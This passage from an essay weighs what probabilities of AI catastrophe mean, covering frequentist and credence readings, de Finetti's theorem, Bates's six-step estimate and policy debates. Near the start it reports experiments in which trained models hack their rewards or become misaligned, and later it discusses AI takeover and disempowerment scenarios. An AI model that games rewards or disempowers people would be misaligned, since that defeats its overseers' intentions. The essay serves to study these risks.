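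Estimating the proportion also requires knowing how often people will use each network. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically on one input in ten million. A million tests would find nothing about 90% of the time, but a billion uses would lead to an average of 100 catastrophic actions. Whether such a network counts as a catastrophic design therefore depends on how many requests it handles.

### From one recipe to every team

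We know the distribution of seeds because a random number generator picks them, but we don't know how training recipes are distributed. In the experiment on reward hacking, the share was 70% at λ = 0 and 20% at λ = 10, so the overall share would depend on how many teams used each setting. Teams choose λ themselves, partly based on results like these.

Recipes also differ in ways that teams may not think worth recording. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Other changes seem to matter less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the learning schedule to avoid the problem produced no strong runs that were better aligned and learned the narrow task equally well. It is hard even to list the recipes that a distribution should cover without knowing in advance which details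 matter.

Whether a model that does badly on a test would cause a catastrophe also depends on its abilities and surroundings. A model that writes a violent sentence hasn't hurt anyone, and a program that cheats on its tests is only a nuisance in most jobs. Behaviour seen in a test might also not appear when the stakes are real.

Finally, results from present models may not hold for more capable ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment on both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and they found none in models with under 30 billion. The spread between runs can also change with size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs each for a smaller and a larger version of BERT. After removing the variation due to the test set's limited size, the estimated standard deviation in the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller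 version and 2.08 for the larger.

Knowing why a failure happens can justify applying a result to other systems. In the coin game, the training data were consistent with both goals, and a more capable agent would face the same ambiguity, though it might resolve it differently. Hacking in seven of ten runs isn't by itself a reason to expect a 70% rate in another system.

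## Reading the proportion as a frequency or as a degree of belief

A laboratory can train one small network a thousand times and count the failures, but nobody can do that with agents able to remake the world. A claim that 30% of friendly designs would lead to catastrophe is therefore not a count. The figure might describe an imagined series of attempts, a chance in the building process, or real attempts on other planets. It might also describe the speaker's confidence, as Karnofsky's 90% did.

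### Repeating the attempt in imagination

Hypothetical frequentism, as Hájek defines it in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, holds that the probability of an attribute in a class is p if and only if the share of members with that attribute would approach p in an infinite sequence of them. On this reading, 30% of friendly AI designs lead to catastrophe if the share of catastrophes would approach 30% in an endless series of attempts.

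Perhaps the strongest objection is that there is no fact about what such a series would contain. A fair coin that someone tossed forever might land heads every time, since it might land heads on any given toss. Frequentists often answer that the share of heads provably settles at one half with probability 1. But the proof assumes that each toss has a probability of one half of landing heads, so frequentists can't use it to explain what that probability is.

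An endless series of attempts at powerful AI is even harder to imagine than an endless series of tosses. The first catastrophe might end the series, so the repetitions have to be replays of history. If every replay copies every decision and random seed, and the world is deterministic, all the replays end the same way and the frequency is 0 or 100%. If the details can vary, we need to say which ones vary and how often. For example, there will be more catastrophes if half the teams skip their tests than if a tenth of them do. Choosing how often each detail varies means choosing the weighting over designs, which we hoped to get from the frequency. The limiting frequency also depends on the order of the attempts, as it did for the endless lists of programs.

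In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger (2022) accepts that infinite sequences make bad models, but argues that frequentists don't need them. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer cigar, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. An infinitely long cigar would be a cylinder, but if we stretch a cylinder of the same radius, its ratio approaches 2. The infinite shape therefore has no clear ratio, but 2.36 is still an excellent approximation for long, finite cigars. Steeger thinks a limiting frequency likewise approximates the roughly stable frequencies in finite series of trials.

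This works for repeated training runs, where the share of failures becomes fairly stable after a few hundred runs. It doesn't help with the first agents able to remake the world, because there is no finite series of trials to approximate. Steeger aims to explain only the probabilities that scientists use for repeatable trials.

### A chance in the building process

Another reply is that the frequencies follow from the chance. If a training recipe has a 30% chance of producing a bad network, a thousand independent runs will usually produce between about 270 and 330 bad ones. The recipe has this chance even if the laboratory runs it only once. On this view, imagined repetitions are just a vivid way to describe the chance.

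This gives the proportion a clear meaning wherever such a physical chance exists. A random number generator that picks a seed comes close enough to having one. It is less clear whether there is a physical chance that a tired engineer will skip a test, or that a government will demand a second review. Van der Meulen's thousands of programmers made errors at fairly regular rates, and we can treat a regular rate as a chance without knowing the physics behind it, but the first teams to build world-changing agents won't have such a record.

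The chance that a friendly design leads to catastrophe also changes with time, so it has no definite value unless we specify a moment. In the earlier example, a specification has a 30% chance of a flaw that ruins every agent. Before anyone writes the specification, each team's chance of catastrophe is 30%. Once it is written, the chance is either 0 or 100%, even if nobody can tell which. Someone deciding how much to spend on drafting needs the earlier chance, while a team about to switch on its machine needs the later one.

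In practice, nobody knows these chances, so people have credences about them, like the observer who couldn't tell whether the builders were careful or reckless.

### Other civilisations

A frequentist can avoid imagined trials by counting only real ones. Hájek (1996), in *Mises redux-redux*, calls this finite frequentism. On this view, the probability of an attribute in a finite class is the share of the class's actual members that have it. With no attempts so far, the share of catastrophes is zero divided by zero. If there are ever seven attempts, the share will be a multiple of one seventh, so it can't be 30%.

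There might be more attempts elsewhere in the universe. If a million civilisations each built one powerful agent, the share that ended in catastrophe would be a fact, even though we couldn't find it out. However, extraterrestrials would presumably aim their agents at their own values, so most of their designs wouldn't share our specification. By counting them, we would answer the broader question of how often agents aimed at their builders' values, whatever those are, lead to catastrophe.

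The apparent absence of other civilisations is weak evidence about the proportion. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note a link with the Great Filter, the hypothesis that most advanced civilisations perish before they colonise much of space. But an AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, and we see no sign of that either. Also, very few civilisations may ever have arisen.

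An infinite universe could contain infinitely many near-copies of Earth, with teams working from the same specification as ours. Infinitely many of their attempts would succeed and infinitely many would fail, so the proportion of failures would depend on how we count. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and they face it in theories of eternal inflation, where space keeps growing and producing new regions forever. A common approach is to count everything up to a cutoff time and see how the proportion changes as the cutoff moves later.

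An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose the number of civilisations that begin an attempt doubles every century. Half of all attempts end in catastrophe, which takes one century, and the other half succeed, which takes three. If we follow every attempt to its end, the share of catastrophes is 50%. If we count only the attempts that have ended by a cutoff date, we include catastrophes that began at least one century before it, but only successes that began at least three centuries before it. The number of attempts quadruples over those two extra centuries, so we count four catastrophes for every success, a share of 80% however late the cutoff. If the number of attempts grew tenfold every century, the share would be 99%.

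We could calculate the share by following every attempt to its end and treat that as the right one. This seems sensible here because the example specifies that half of the attempts begun in each century fail. In an infinite universe, we would still have to decide how to group the attempts before calculating the share, and different groupings could give different answers.

### Belief without repetition

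A credence doesn't require repeated attempts, because a person can be 30% confident of something that happens only once. It also seems to give less information than a proportion. Someone who is 30% confident that the first friendly AI will cause a catastrophe hasn't said what share of such AIs would do so.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who thought that all probabilities were degrees of belief, found a connection between frequencies and degrees of belief. It concerns a forecaster who considers an endless sequence of attempts and thinks their order is irrelevant. She finds "success, success, failure" exactly as probable as "failure, success, success", and rearranging any longer series of results doesn't change its probability for her either. Statisticians call such a sequence of attempts exchangeable.

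According to de Finetti's theorem, she must then reason as if there were a fixed but unknown proportion of failures, p, and as if she had spread her credence over its possible values. Her probability for a particular sequence of n attempts with k failures is the average, over those values, of

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

For example, suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Her probability for a failure followed by a success is half of 0.2 × 0.8 plus half of 0.4 × 0.6, or 20%, and her probability for a success followed by a failure is the same. The theorem also implies that she is certain the share of failures would settle at some value if the attempts went on forever, though she may not know which value.

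So the proportion makes sense to her even if she doesn't believe in physical chances. It summarises how the result of one attempt would change her forecast for the next. The table compares three forecasters who all give a 30% probability that the first attempt fails.

| Opinion about the proportion | Second attempt fails, if the first succeeded | Second attempt fails, if the first failed | Credence that most attempts would fail |
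|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% credence that all fail, 70% that none do | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Credence spread out around 30% | 27% | 36% | 9% |

The top row matches the earlier example of independent failures, and the middle row matches the example of a flaw that every agent shares. The forecaster in the bottom row reasons roughly as if she had already seen three failures in ten attempts. After s successes and f failures, her probability that the next attempt fails is (3 + f)/(10 + s + f), so one success lowers it to 3/11.

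The last column bears on the claim that most friendly designs would lead to catastrophe. Someone with a 30% credence that the first attempt will end in catastrophe could be certain that this claim is false, or could have a 30% credence that it is true. So we can't tell from her probability for the first attempt how likely she thinks the claim is. We would have to ask how a success or a failure would change her mind.

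The theorem applies to endless sequences and can fail for short ones. Suppose she is sure that exactly one of two attempts will fail, but has no idea which. The order doesn't matter to her, but no distribution over p gives her probabilities. Ruling out two failures requires p to be 0, which would make two successes certain, and she has ruled that out too. The problem goes away if the real attempts could be the start of a much longer exchangeable sequence.

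### Are the attempts similar enough?

Exchangeability is a strong assumption about AI projects. If teams learn from each other's near misses, later attempts are safer than earlier ones, so the order matters. The order also matters if agents become more powerful each year, though this may make later attempts more dangerous.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk could come from differing views about which attempts belong to the same sequence. Suppose the forecaster in the bottom row counts every deployed AI system as the same kind of attempt, and she has seen 10,000 deployments without a catastrophe. Her probability that the next one leads to catastrophe is 3/10,010, or 0.03%. If she thinks that agents able to remake the world are a different kind, those deployments don't have to change her 30%. Yudkowsky took the second view when he refused to treat a superintelligence in the real world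 as another draw from the barrel he had tested.

She can take a position between those extremes. De Finetti extended his theory to cases with several groups, where the order is irrelevant within each group but not between them. She would then have one unknown proportion for weak systems, another for powerful agents, and a joint distribution over the two. If she thinks both proportions depend on the same things, such as how well training instils the intended goal, successes with weak systems should make her more optimistic about powerful agents. If she thinks weak systems are safe only because they can't do much damage, those successes should hardly affect her view of powerful agents.

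Whether attempts seem similar also depends on what she knows. Two teams might seem alike to her until she learns that one has cancelled its safety tests. She can reasonably assume exchangeability before she learns this and drop the assumption afterwards, but she would then need to adjust her original proportion before applying it to either team.

If a failure kills everyone, nobody will be left to use the table's column for a failed first attempt. Observers can learn only from successes, partial failures and systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, so what they learn will depend mostly on how they think these cases relate to a powerful agent.

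### A distribution over the risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates also starts from a distribution over possible risks, but uses it to argue that the risk is lower than people think. To estimate how likely an out-of-control AGI is to cause a catastrophe, given that someone invents AGI, Bates broke the question into six steps and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability for each. Bates adapted five of the steps from an earlier report by Carlsmith and added one about deliberate catastrophic tasks, to separate an out-of-control AGI from one that people misuse.

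| Step, given the ones before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets a chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
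| This is an existential catastrophe for humans | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. To account for how widely the answers differed, Bates ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied them. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more.

One low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% can't raise that. A world is therefore high-risk only if the answers at every step are high. Bates took the method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be so many. If God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is 5 billion, but an empty sky only means that the coin landed tails.

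Cappelen and colleagues also multiply probabilities across steps, but their steps are ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban such AI, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They compare these to four coins, each with its own bias, and humanity dies only if all four land tails. An optimist who gives each way of surviving a 90% chance, if the earlier ones fail, gets a 0.01% probability of destruction. A pessimist who gives each one 10% gets about 66%. Their estimates of the chance that each way fails differ by a factor of 9, which multiplies to a factor of 6,561 in the result.

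The first two coins determine whether anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, so they should not count toward the question about designs. Leaving them out raises the optimist's probability of destruction from 0.01% to 1% and the pessimist's from 66% to 81%. These are still probabilities for the whole world, which may include AIs whose builders never aimed at human values.

### Which average to use for a bet

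Bates summarised the simulations with a geometric mean, which gave a best estimate of 1.6%. Critics in the essay's discussion thread objected that this is the wrong average for a bet. One gave the example of a fair coin flip that determines whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The probability that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the ordinary average of the two chances, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 10%.

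Bates replied that the essay used the geometric mean of the odds, not of the probabilities. The odds of heads are 99 to 1 in one case and 1 to 99 in the other, so their geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. That answers the first example but not another from the thread, in which a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, so the player's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

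The ordinary average is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. If many people took this bet, each with a freshly chosen coin, they would win a quarter of the time and gain $5 on average (0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20). Anyone who trusted the 9% figure would expect to lose money and so would turn the bet down.

The geometric mean of odds is better used to combine forecasts. If three equally good forecasters give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, the combined odds are 1 to 100. But most of Bates's 5,000 results aren't anybody's forecast, because they mix one person's answer to the first question with other people's answers to the rest. One critic suggested pooling people's answers to each question with the geometric mean, then taking the ordinary average over the uncertainty that remained.

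If the six answers are drawn independently, the simple average of the products should be close to the product of the averages, which is 18.7%. The essay puts the simple average at perhaps around 15%, and one critic used 9.65%, possibly from a different version of the model. All of these are several times higher than 1.6%, so showing how spread out the risk is doesn't lower the fair betting probability.

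The independent draws are also a weakness, as Bates acknowledges. Suppose there are two steps and two respondents, one who answers 90% to both and one who answers 10% to both. Drawing the answer to each step independently gives an average risk of 25%. Keeping each person's answers together gives (81% + 1%)/2, or 41%.

Another critic noticed that the distribution depends on which uncertainties we put into it. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could be an even mixture of a 1% risk and a 19% risk, or a 90% credence in a risk of 0.1% and a 10% credence in a risk of 99.1%. Both average 10%, and we can't tell from a single draw which description is right. For an exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem fixes the distribution, because different distributions over p lead to different predictions about later attempts. Bates doesn't describe such a sequence, so it isn't clear what is supposed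 to stay fixed in a "world" with a 3% risk.

Still, the spread matters if people can learn something before they act. In the example with two coins, a player who first found out the unfair coin's bias would bet only when the chance of winning was 49%. Her average gain would be $14.50 instead of $5, so the information would be worth up to $9.50. Bates similarly advises spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and especially whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower humanity.

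### Using more than one probability

Some people who publish credences warn readers not to read them too precisely. One alignment researcher put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, but advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

A set of probabilities can represent such vagueness. Instead of a single credence in catastrophe, a person might have every value from 1% to 40%. Suppose switching on a machine is worth +1 if it goes well and −9 if it ends in catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. At 1% the expected value is +0.9, and at 40% it is −3. The person therefore needs a further rule to decide, such as choosing the action whose worst expected value is best. Under that rule, the person would leave the machine off.

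Evidence can also narrow a set, unless the set is too permissive. The forecaster with the spread-out opinion reasoned as if she had already seen ten attempts with three failures. Someone less sure could keep the ten imaginary attempts but allow anywhere from zero to ten failures among them. His probability that the first real attempt fails then ranges from 0 to 100%. After 90 real successes, the highest value is 10/100, so the range shrinks to 0 to 10%. If he also allowed any number of imaginary attempts, the range would stay at 0 to 100% no matter how many successes he saw.

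Lohn (2026) makes a related proposal in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, we might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. But we know of only one star among six sides, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility reflects how much we don't know about the die.

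Lohn applies this to a group of forecasters who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. They might have strong evidence on both sides and assign 25% of their certainty to extinction, 75% to survival and none to ignorance. Or they might assign 0.1% to extinction, 0.3% to survival and 99.6% to ignorance. If we leave out the ignorance, the probability of extinction is 25% in both cases, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) is 1/4. But the Plausibility of extinction is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

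A credence doesn't show how much evidence supports it. De Finetti's approach can partly show this, though, because a forecaster with little evidence will revise her credence more after seeing an attempt. To produce Lohn's numbers, someone also has to judge how certain the experts are, and he warns that analysts can turn one stated probability into very different figures for Belief and ignorance. He recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

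### What a bet can establish

Defenders of single credences often appeal to betting. A person's credence is 30% if she considers $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe. If her prices are inconsistent, others can profit at her expense whatever happens. Suppose she prices $100 tickets on heads and tails of the same coin at $10 each, as she would if she used the geometric mean of the 1% and 99% probabilities. A bookmaker can buy both tickets for $20 and collect $100 whichever way the coin lands.

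But the argument doesn't require her to buy and sell at the same price. Someone with a set of probabilities from 1% to 40% could buy the catastrophe ticket for no more than $1, sell it for no less than $40, and refuse anything in between, and nobody could guarantee a profit by trading with her. The usual reply is that real decisions don't always let people refuse. A team must either switch the machine on or leave it off, and doing nothing is also a choice for a government.

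Even when the argument works, it only tests whether credences are consistent with each other. Someone who is 1% confident of catastrophe and 99% confident of survival passes, and so does someone with those numbers reversed.

Bets about extinction also have a practical problem, since anyone who bet on extinction and won could not collect. One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. An optimist gives her $100 now, and she repays it with a premium if humanity still exists on an agreed date. If she thinks extinction by then is 30% likely, she breaks even, ignoring interest, by promising about $143, because 70% of $143 is about $100. But the terms people accept also depend on how badly they want money now and whether they trust each other to pay, so the terms are a rough guide to what people believe about extinction.

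### Probabilities and public policy

Even a sincere and consistent credence might be a poor basis for law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number expressing only someone's hunch doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions.

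They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. She can argue from past cases, but extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. She can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small impacts and the energy of large ones. No such theory exists for how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record on other questions.

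Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecasting record can't show much about rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, for a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster scored better. A rival who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million catastrophe overestimates it by a factor of 10,000, but her record would look almost perfect.

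They also suggest that scoring rules encourage forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because the rules heavily penalise giving a very low probability to something that then happens. This isn't quite right for the logarithmic rule they discuss, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports her average credence. But if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, that average is about 0.5%, which is still proportionally much closer to the high figure.

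The estimates vary a lot. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Data about harm from today's AI don't resolve the disagreement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction. But that result would apply to current technology, and the worry is about future AI.

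One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter replied that if nobody can justify a high probability of catastrophe, nobody can justify a low one either, so their argument doesn't show that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. This seems right, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. That is a principle about legitimate government, and better forecasts wouldn't settle whether it is correct. Someone could equally hold that AI developers owe a justification to the people they put at risk.

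Another researcher suggested starting with the decision and asking how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular policy. A measure that imposes little burden, such as requiring laboratories to report serious incidents, might be justified at a risk of 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament are above that, so the disagreement between them wouldn't affect the decision. If a more burdensome measure were justified only above 1%, the median AI expert would support it and the median forecaster would oppose it.
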